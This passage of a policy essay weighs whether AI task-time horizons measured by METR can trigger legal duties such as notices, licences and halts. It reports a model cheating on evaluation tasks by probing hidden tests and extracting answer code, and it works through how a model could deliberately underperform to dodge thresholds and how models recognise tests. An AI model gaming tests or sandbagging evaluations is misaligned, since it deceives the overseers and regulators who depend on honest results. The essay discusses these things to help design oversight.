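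METR notes that businesses, by contrast, will find some work worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. But nobody can measure a horizon at that level yet. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken, because a test with 2% broken tasks would give every model a 99% horizon of zero. Extending the fitted curve doesn't give a figure a statute could use. For the original Opus 4.6 figures, it puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds.

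The 50% figure is therefore the better trigger for duties that guard against misuse and loss of control. The 80% figure is more useful to customers, and a law could require developers to publish it without basing other duties on it.

### Errors that METR's interval leaves out

METR's interval accounts for chance in the choice of test tasks but treats the human times as exact, though they are far from exact. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid human timing, only an expert's estimate. Tasks with timings typically have about four attempts each.

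ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons. Random errors widened the intervals by only 14%. But a shared error, in which the people METR timed were all faster or slower than the professionals they represent by as much as individuals differ from one another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, and a 40-hour model's anywhere from 17 to 92. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. METR also uses the geometric mean of the successful times, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

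A shared error does less damage in law than in science. It applies to every developer alike, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the start of a duty by a little over four months in either direction. A legislature can also settle most of the error by defining human time in the statute, for example as the geometric mean time of successful attempts by professionals with about five years' experience. Other choices of people or average would then not affect whether a developer has crossed the threshold.

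Definitions don't help if the error grows with task length. METR researcher Tom Cunningham points out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so consistently misjudging how long they take would also distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested the shape of the curve, using two models. One replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, and the other also gave each task a hidden difficulty of its own. They fitted the models to four-fifths of the families of related tasks and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every fifth. Both models predicted better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy, though much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.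 For some of those AIs, the new estimate was outside METR's original 95% interval.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line above 30 minutes, but the longest tasks in that set took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. When they ignored how long tasks take humans and scored each AI on overall ability, the rescaled scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's figure may therefore be a sound measure of general software ability while the unit, hours, is only approximately right. That would be enough for a legal threshold, as long as nobody argues in court that a model with a 41-hour horizon can do a 41-hour job.

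Other analysts think the standard itself is wrong because people also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A legislator who cares about when AI overtakes people would want this measure, and would have less time to act.

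Forecasts are less reliable than measurements. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth models to the 228-task data, and they explained the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. A licence to train depends on that kind of forecast. According to the paper's full title, the 80% horizons are also off by an order of magnitude, which is another reason not to attach duties to them.

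### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's task horizon before OpenAI released the model in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated the runs with cheating.

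An invented example shows why. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of 16-hour tasks, cheats its way to a pass on another 20%, and fails the rest. If the shift is the same at every length and *β* is 0.52, the three obvious rules give very different horizons:

- Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon of about 7 hours.
- Leaving those runs out gives 50% and 16 hours.
- Counting them as passes gives 60% and 35 hours.

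If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and lighter duties. A statute should probably require developers to report the horizon under all three rules and use the longest one for the security and containment duties, because a model that breaks into the testing software has shown a skill that those duties are meant to guard against.

### Benchmarks against real work

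All of this assumes that the benchmark measures something that matters outside the test, and METR's list of limits gives reasons to doubt that. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. If that ratio still held, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on such tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price ought to reflect the hours involved. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole work than when a program checks the result.

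Similar growth in other fields doesn't answer this criticism by itself. In a reply to readers at Transformer, an AI newsletter, the critic who wrote *Against the METR graph* objected that the other benchmarks share METR's faults, because many of their figures for how long humans take are guesses, their tasks are just as artificial, and companies train their models to do well on all of them.

OpenAI published figures from its own offices in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. The main result, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon on real work at around two or three hours, whereas METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's at about 40 hours. OpenAI's agents would therefore need a licence if the law used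 METR's measure, but a notice if it used the company's own. Success also varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

The gap is wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with the horizons one would expect from benchmarks. Naam, an author and investor, estimated the expected horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. The results were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's ratios put OpenAI at about 12 minutes and Google at about 9, and Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes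 for OpenAI. All three are below the lowest rung of the illustrative ladder.

Naam records three objections, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The first is fair, since the conversion adds error. Outsiders can't check the second because Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for that.

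The remaining objection, that some of the tasks employees delegate may be impossible, is a strong one. Suppose that nobody can do a share *m* of tasks of every length, and that agents follow METR's curve on the others. Their 80% horizon is then the length *t* at which (t/h)^β = (1 − m)/0.8 − 1. With a *β* of 0.52, the 80% horizon is nearly four times shorter if 10% of tasks are impossible, and 39 times shorter if 17% are, which would account for the whole gap that Naam found. With a *β* of 0.86, the same 17% makes it only nine times shorter. The 50% horizon shrinks only about twofold with 17% impossible tasks, even with a *β* of 0.52, so impossible tasks can't explain why OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of two or three hours instead of 40.

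The choice of whose time to count may explain more of that. METR's times come from people new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders to fix issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's figures are for its own researchers, a three-hour task there could take one of METR's contractors 15 hours or more. Twelve minutes could likewise become one to three and a half hours, which would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. The size of this correction is a guess, because the 5-to-18 range comes from a single software project, but its direction is hard to doubt. A statute that refers to "a skilled person" without specifying whether that person knows the project leaves room for a tenfold disagreement.

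### Work that needs judgement

Agents still do worse where no program can check the answer. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, ends with "getting harder to measure", and the update's tests of judgement show why. None of the AI-designed tests was useful to METR's staff, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends for work like this to remain difficult to establish. Faisal adds that there are few judgement tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the 40-hour figure for the best models is less certain than the figures METR published in 2025.

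Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

A sceptic can fairly conclude that a week-long benchmark horizon is weak evidence that an AI could replace a researcher for a week. That weakens the case for the illustrative ladder's halt at 167 hours in particular. A halt is mainly meant to stop AI from running AI research, which depends on deciding what to try next.

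The gap between benchmark results and real work does much less to weaken the case for the lower rungs of the ladder. An attack on a computer network is a software task, and the attacker knows at once whether it worked. An agent that copies itself to another machine gets an equally clear result. Neither needs code that an employer would accept. The benchmark horizon is therefore most informative about the dangers that most resemble the benchmark tasks, and the office figures are a better guide to how fast AI will change research or employment. A ladder could reasonably use METR's measure for weight security and containment and require evidence from real work before a halt.

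### Five ways to draft around the doubt

Drafters have several standard ways to turn an uncertain measurement into a rule. The table applies them to Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and an imaginary model. The imaginary model has a measured horizon of 40 hours, with an interval of 20 to 80 hours, but its horizon on real work is two or three hours, like that of OpenAI's agents.

| Rule | Claude Opus 4.5 (4.8 hours; interval 1.8 to 20.4) | Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours; interval 5.3 to 66) | Imaginary 40-hour model |
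|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate at 50% | Notify | Test | License |
| Best estimate at 80% | Notify at most | Notify, barely | Notify or test, depending on *β* |
| Lower bound of the 50% interval | Notify | Notify | Test |
| Upper bound of the 50% interval | Test | License | License |
| Benchmark and real work must both cross the line | Notify at most | Test only if real work also reaches 8 hours | Notify |
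| Presumption from the best estimate | Notify | Test, unless the developer shows it is under 8 hours | License, unless the developer shows it is under 40 hours |
| Two wide bands, split at 40 hours | Lower band | Lower band | Upper band |

The choice between the bounds depends on the duty's benefit *B* and cost *C*, as in the earlier test for a worthwhile duty. A duty that does good above a line and harm below it should apply when q > C/(B + C), where *q* is the chance that the true horizon is above the line. When the upper bound of a 95% interval reaches the line, *q* is 2.5%, so starting the duty then makes sense if *B* is about 39 times *C*. Waiting for the lower bound to reach the line makes sense only if *C* is about 39 times *B*.

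Using the upper bound of the estimate suits a notice, which does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. It also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, since a narrower interval usually lowers their duties. It is too strict for licences. By the same rough method as before, there was about an 8% chance that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 40 hours or more, so requiring a licence would be worthwhile only if the benefit were over 11 times the cost. Testing Opus 4.5, which had a 25% chance of being in the workday band, is easier to justify because the benefit would need to be only three times the cost.

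A developer's lawyers would ask for the duty to depend on the lower bound of the horizon's confidence interval, arguing that the state should be nearly certain before it restricts a product. But developers would then benefit from poor tests. An evaluator with few long tasks reports a wide interval, which pulls the lower bound down and reduces what the developer owes. A state with a weak testing programme would therefore regulate the strongest models most lightly.

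Requiring both the 50% and the 80% horizon to cross a line is the same as requiring only the 80% horizon to cross it, because the 80% horizon is always shorter. A second measure has to be a different kind of evidence. A record of delegated work would guard against benchmarks that overstate what models can do, but the developer produces that record and chooses which tasks to delegate. Requiring both the horizon and the record therefore works better for a duty to halt than for a duty to secure weights, which a developer could avoid by filling the record with hard tasks.

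The law could treat the best estimate of a model's horizon as a rebuttable presumption. As under the EU's AI Act, the duty would apply while the developer tried to disprove the estimate. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic might commission several dozen new tasks of 5 to 40 hours, time people on them, and show that the horizon was under eight hours. The developer would pay for the research, and the results would improve the test for everyone. The statute should define what counts as rebuttal. Re-analyzing the same runs with a more favorable formula should not count, because METR has found that its results grow more sensitive to such choices as models approach the limit of the test.

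The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon is 11 times the lower end. The illustrative bands span factors of eight, five and about four, so the interval wouldn't fit inside any of them, even if the estimate fell in the middle. A single band from 1 to 40 hours would contain the whole interval for Opus 4.5, but the interval for Opus 4.6 would still extend above it. With a band that wide, a developer would have no greater duties for a model at 39 hours than for one at one hour, and at the present pace its models would take about 19 months to cross the band.

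It seems best to use the upper bound for notices, use the best estimate with a presumption for tests and licences, and require evidence from real work as well as the benchmark before a halt. Someone who believes, as MIRI does, that going too far would probably cause extinction would set *B* so high at the top rung that the upper bound would be right there too, and no statistical rule can settle that disagreement.

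METR notes that errors are somewhat smaller when it compares two models on the same tasks, because models tend to do well and badly on the same ones. A law could therefore apply a duty to any system with at least three times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test. Its thresholds would need to be far apart, since METR sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% better than another.

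The statute also has to say which measurement counts. Suppose a model's true horizon is 50 hours and each test is accurate to within a factor of two either way at 95% confidence. One test has about a 26% chance of showing less than 40 hours. A developer that commissioned three tests on separate sets of tasks and filed the lowest result would have a 60% chance of avoiding the licence. The remedy is to register each test before it begins and to combine all the results.

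Changing the version of a test causes a similar problem. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 56% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, so no single conversion factor would have returned both models to their earlier horizons. A regulator could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months and let an already licensed model stay at its current level of duty until its next update.

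### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

Timing people on long tasks would help most. Having four people attempt each of 100 tasks of 40 hours would take 16,000 hours, about six times the total in METR's 2025 study. With tasks of 167 hours, it would take 66,800 hours, or roughly 33 working years. At $100 an hour, that is about $6.7 million, which is modest for a government but far more than METR has spent on any of its published timings. Time is a harder constraint than money, because a month-long task takes at least a month to time, and the best model's horizon grows by about a fifth during that month.

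Real-work data would cost less to collect, since the developers already have it. A regulator could require every large developer to report success rates for delegated tasks in a common format, sorted by length and type, and then hire outsiders to attempt a random sample of the tasks. That would show how much longer newcomers take than insiders. Giving the same people the tasks that agents failed would show how many were impossible. Knowing both numbers would settle most of the argument between Naam and the benchmark's defenders.

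Nobody has published a good test of whether horizons predict danger. The workday rung would produce the data, because every developer on it would report both a horizon and results on cyberattacks, weapons and escape from monitoring. If models with longer horizons consistently did worse on those safety tests, using the horizon to trigger legal duties would be justified despite its wide intervals. If the link were weak after a few dozen reports, a legislature should keep the tests but base the trigger on something else.

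## Whether a regulator could keep pace and enforce the bands

Even a correct measurement is little use if the frontier leaves a band before anyone has written the rules for it. The frontier stays in a band for d × log₂(b/a) months, where *a* and *b* are the band's lower and upper limits and *d* is the doubling time in months. The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months, which Faisal reports from METR's November update, and seven months, which METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

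| Band | Doublings | Months in band at 3.6 per doubling | Months in band at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour (1 to 8 hours) | 3.0 | 10.8 | 21.0 |
| Workday (8 to 40) | 2.3 | 8.4 | 16.3 |
| Week (40 to 167) | 2.1 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| All three | 7.4 | 26.6 | 51.7 |

Estimates based on individual models are rougher. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours in November takes 1.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, which is between the two columns. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that this figure could be badly wrong.

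*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It argued that recent gains had come from scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that further scaling would get harder once this training took up a sizable part of computing budgets. The November update shows no slowdown so far. The post also guessed that AI would double the speed of companies' own research only when horizons reached about six months, perhaps in early 2028, but METR estimated in November that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before. Legislators should draft for the faster column rather than the seven-month one, since a band that is ready early places no burden on developers until a system reaches it.

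### Rules that take longer than a band

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. A ladder of duties that took as long would take effect after frontier models had crossed all three bands, even at the slower pace. The comparison is a little unfair because, as Hadfield recounts, lawmakers added the rules for generative AI only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But counting from then still gives 44 months, and at the current pace models would cross all three bands in fewer than 27.

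If a rule takes *D* months to write and must be in force when the best horizon reaches a threshold *T*, work must start when that horizon is T/2^(D/d), where *d* is the doubling time in months. If the rule requires a halt at 167 hours and takes two years to write, work must start at 1.6 hours. A legislature would have had to begin in the summer of 2025, around the time GPT-5 came out. With a one-year process, it could have waited until the summer of 2026, when the best horizon was about 17 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, a two-year process could start at about 16 hours.

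Deciding applications is a separate problem. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If five developers kept up that pace and each model went through the week rung's four hold points, the regulator would have to make 96 decisions a year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an idea of the work a thorough review takes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the Anthropic assessment, or roughly 27 person-weeks. The 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit could do about 60 reviews of that depth a year if they did nothing else.

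Most hold points would need much less work than that, especially when a new model closely resembled the last one. But a regulator couldn't simply take longer over the difficult cases, because the best horizon grows by about 60% in eleven weeks. A review as long as those for nuclear plants would take longer than the best horizon takes to pass through all three bands.

### Drafting for a moving frontier

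One remedy is delegated updating, which is faster than legislation because an agency can change the thresholds or the test without a new law. But the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act on the AI Act's thresholds, and can extend this by another three. The best horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in those six months.

An agency with the power to change thresholds could loosen them under pressure from companies or ministers, with much less publicity than a parliamentary vote would attract. A statute could let officials tighten a threshold alone but require the legislature's consent to relax one. That would suit the rules on security but not those on notices, because the threshold for notices will need to be relaxed as the task horizons of frontier models lengthen.

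When METR moved to its larger task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A regulator that changed its test and wanted to compare licensed models on the new one would have to make developers keep the older models in working order.

The legislature could also write every rung at the start, with each taking effect when a system reaches its band, so that nobody has to win a vote during an emergency. But a licence rung is useless without an office to issue licences. The EU gave its high-risk rules a fixed starting date, then postponed them when the technical standards were late. A ladder could give the regulator an earlier deadline than the developers. For example, when any system reached a quarter of the next threshold, about seven months before the threshold at the current pace, officials would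 have to publish their tests and the government would have to release the money for staff. One bad measurement could still trigger a heavy duty, or a duty could start after the assumptions behind it have stopped being true.

Licensing decisions could have deadlines with default outcomes. Under American drug law, a company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. If the default is approval, an overworked regulator lets dangerous systems through when it misses a deadline. If a review catches half of the dangerous systems, but officials choose applications at random and finish only 60 of the year's 96 reviews in time, the share they catch falls from 50% to 31%. If the default is refusal, officials could block a product indefinitely by doing nothing, and a court would have no stated reasons to review.

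If the regulator doesn't respond, it seems sensible for the outcome to depend on whether the step can be undone. A developer could be allowed to offer a model on its own servers to a larger group of customers, because the regulator can still suspend it. A release of downloadable weights should not go ahead without explicit approval.

The hardest drafting problem arises when a model changes bands after release because someone has built better tools for it. For example, a developer might release a model with a 30-hour task horizon, after safety tests but without a licence, and a new scaffold might later raise that horizon to 60 hours. If the original duties apply permanently, developers have a reason to release models just below a threshold and add a better scaffold afterwards. If the new duties apply in full at once, customers may lose a product they depend on because of something a third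 party did.

A compromise would start the stricter security and internal-use rules on the day of the new measurement, since these mostly affect the developer, and give the company perhaps 60 days to apply for a licence while it kept selling the system. The public would be using an unlicensed week-band system for at least two of the seven months that the frontier spends in that band. The regulator also has to find out about the scaffold. It could pay a reward to anyone who showed that a released system had a longer horizon than its developer had filed, though it would need staff to check the claims.

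### Who takes the measurement

Developers could measure their own systems, since they have the models and usage logs and can start testing months before an outsider has access. But two cases from 2026 give reasons for caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems. In August, as Brinsa describes, the public version of Anthropic's next report was more reassuring than the private one. Outsiders know about both cases because Anthropic had invited METR to look, and self-certification without such a review would have left both reports unchallenged.

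Outside evaluators already test some models, but they don't cover every risk. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) listed outside testers for most risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for biological weapons risks. CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular tested for hacking, and Apollo Research tested for sandbagging. The card listed no outside tester for AI self-improvement, the risk a horizon ladder is mainly meant to address.

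The terms of access have also varied with the sensitivity of the subject. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. With exceptions noted in the report, the redacted information was not important to the conclusions. In the November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, the company removed most of the key evidence.

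Even without redactions, the public may be unable to check the evidence behind a company's report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR's own rules add to the secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they use a codename for it.

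METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (computing credit for running its models). METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided access and tokens. A company that can withdraw access has some influence over an evaluator even when it does not pay them. After an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025, METR wrote that its own practices at the time would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

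The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI is about the same weakness from the employees' side. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its audit of the incident. OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, and said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told Wang that the reason was her access to an executive's email. Wang replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

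OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three researchers wrote in a joint letter that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Whoever is right, an evaluator that depends on company staff for information can suddenly lose its main contact, and the remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell it.

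A statute could protect those conversations. California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain managers, but it probably doesn't cover routine contact with a private evaluator. A ladder could define what a company must tell its evaluator, forbid the company from punishing staff who share that information, and refer disputes over trade secrets to the regulator.

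Government institutes can obtain evidence more easily because the law can compel a company to hand it over. Mowshowitz lists what Anthropic showed METR, including training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for future ones, and wants Congress to subpoena the company to see the full report. Officials can keep trade secrets confidential, and they don't need a developer's goodwill to come back next year. But government institutes have small staffs and answer to politicians. The American review framework of 2026 remained secret for months, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it treated companies alike.

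Hadfield has proposed what she calls regulatory markets, in which private companies develop and deliver regulatory services. Developers might shop for a lenient supplier, but regulators could prevent that by assigning the evaluator themselves and collecting the fee from the developer. A reasonable division of work would have the developer measure first, an assigned evaluator repeat a sample of the runs, and a government institute keep the secret tasks and settle disputes. However, there may not be enough evaluators. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from inside METR that it and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle even to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

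### Tests that run out, and models that recognise them

A regulator would need a steady supply of very long tasks. The longest tasks in METR's 2026 set took people about 30 hours, and its measurements became unreliable above 16 hours, so a test seems to need tasks nearly twice as long as the horizon it measures. At that ratio, enforcing a halt at 167 hours would require some tasks of about 310 hours. Paying people $100 an hour to attempt each of 30 such tasks four times would cost about $3.7 million, and each attempt would take nearly two months of full-time work. The frontier could reach 167 hours around July 2027, so the work would have to start very soon.

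A task may also stop being useful if it leaks, because developers might train on it. To keep its tasks private, METR will test an open model only through a hosting company that retains no data. METR reported in its November update that AI cannot yet write useful replacement tasks. A regulator could charge applicants for new tasks, or use experts' guesses of how long tasks take instead of timed attempts and accept a larger error.

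Models that underperform on purpose are a worse problem, because a small amount of it is enough. Suppose a model with a true horizon *h* deliberately fails a share *s* of the runs it would otherwise have passed, at every task length. On METR's curve, its measured 50% horizon *t* then satisfies:

(t/h)^β = 1 − 2s

A model with a 60-hour horizon would appear to have a 40-hour horizon if it deliberately failed about 15% of the runs it would otherwise pass at a *β* of 0.86, or under 10% at a *β* of 0.52. A regulator could hardly detect that from the scores, because capable models fail many runs anyway.

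Evidence so far suggests that today's models can tell some tests apart, a necessary step towards gaming them. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. The study doesn't show that any model lowered its score, but it does mean that good behaviour in the workday rung's safety tests is weaker evidence than it looks, and that a model that wanted to appear less capable would often know when to try.

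In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable work. The approach also depends on models continuing to reason in a form that people can read and that reflects what they are doing. The dismissed OpenAI researchers urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models closely. A law could require developers to do this, and could let them file a short horizon only if an evaluator has been able to read the reasoning behind the model's failures.

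Customer use could also provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. If customers regularly got a system to complete tasks far longer than its filed horizon, the regulator could presume the test was wrong and order another. This check works only after release, so it comes too late for the most dangerous abilities.

### Work that falls outside the bands

Developers use their models internally before releasing them, so their best internal model is usually ahead of the best one on sale. If the gap were three months, a developer selling a 40-hour system would have one of about 71 hours internally. If the bands applied only at release, the developer could use that system to work on its successor without a licence. METR advised the US government in 2025 to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research and come to rely on AI. METR's pilot with four companies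 suggests that outsiders can assess agents inside a company, at least when the company agrees. Enforcing an internal-use rule against an unwilling developer would require inspectors with access to its computing cluster records, because a company can hide a model's name more easily than the power and chips the model uses.

A group of agents can also do a job that is too long for any one of them. METR's measure deliberately leaves out long jobs that someone can cut into short pieces, but a legislator has to think about them. Suppose a planner divides a 40-hour job into *n* one-hour pieces, each agent succeeds at a piece with probability *p*, and a program checks every result and allows *r* attempts. The whole job then succeeds with probability:

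(1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

With 40 pieces and *p* at one half, a single attempt at each has less than one chance in a trillion of completing them all. Ten attempts at each raise the chance to 96%. Agents from the bottom of the hour band could therefore finish a week's work, provided that the pieces were separate, the checker was reliable, and no piece was beyond the agents' ability. Most long projects don't meet those conditions, because later steps depend on what someone learned in earlier ones. But parts of a cyberattack may meet them, since searching many machines for a weakness is easy to divide and the attacker can check each hit. Chan describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a "swarm".

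To stop a company from avoiding a licence by selling a hundred one-hour agents that work together as a 40-hour system, a regulator could measure the agents and their planner as one system and place the duties on whoever runs the planner. But a customer could still buy ordinary agents and write their own planner, and a rule based on the number of agents would also cover a translation company that runs a thousand of them on unrelated documents. The seller might notice a coordinated group from its pattern of use, so the seller should probably have the duty to look for one.

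Downloadable models pass through the same bands later. If the best ones stay about three months behind the closed frontier, they will reach 40 hours around February 2027 and 167 hours around October. If a halt stopped every licensed developer in July, it would then be about three months before anyone could download a month-band model made outside the law's reach, unless the makers of open models slowed down because they had no leader to follow. Open models can also cross a line after release, when no company is in a position to respond. For example, somebody's scaffold could double a 20-hour model's horizon to 40 hours.

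A regulator can still act on the businesses around an open model. Hosting companies could refuse to serve an unlicensed model, and Hadfield's proposal would penalise commercial buyers that use an unregistered one. She leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should also have to check registration. Even if it had to, the rule would do little to stop a criminal from running the model on a rented computer.

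### A late and leaky ladder against none

Supporters can accept most of this and still want the ladder. Its rules would apply to the companies that reach each new ability first, when the rest of the world is least prepared. Even if an open model arrives three months later, defenders will have had that time to fix software and screen orders for dangerous materials. A ladder that starts late misses the first systems in a band but still covers later ones. Enforcing the lower rungs would also give a regulator the staff and records needed for a stricter rule. Hadfield hopes that a registry of models would be the "seed crystal" for any agency that later evidence showed was needed.

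Sceptics answer that a leaky rule can be worse than nothing if it moves dangerous work somewhere with less supervision. Suppose a ladder cuts the expected harm from covered work by a fraction *r*, but drives a share *s* of that work into secret internal projects, open models or other countries, where it does *m* times as much harm. The ladder reduces harm overall only if:

(1 − s)(1 − r) + sm < 1

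If *r* is 30%, the ladder still helps as long as *m* is below 3.7 when a tenth of the work moves, or below about 1.6 when a third moves. Nobody has measured *s* or *m* for AI, so each side can pick values that suit it. Sceptics add that customers may treat a licence as proof of safety, and that the few people able to test these systems well would spend their time on filings. Some also doubt that the danger is large enough to justify the ladder. Hadfield cites Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as very sure that fears of human extinction are ridiculous and that regulation will throttle innovation.

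The supporters' reply is strongest for notices and security rules, which give a developer little reason to move and are useful even when some companies escape them. It is weakest for the halt, because a company that has to stop altogether has every reason to move its work, as do its staff and investors, and whoever keeps going outside the law takes the lead.
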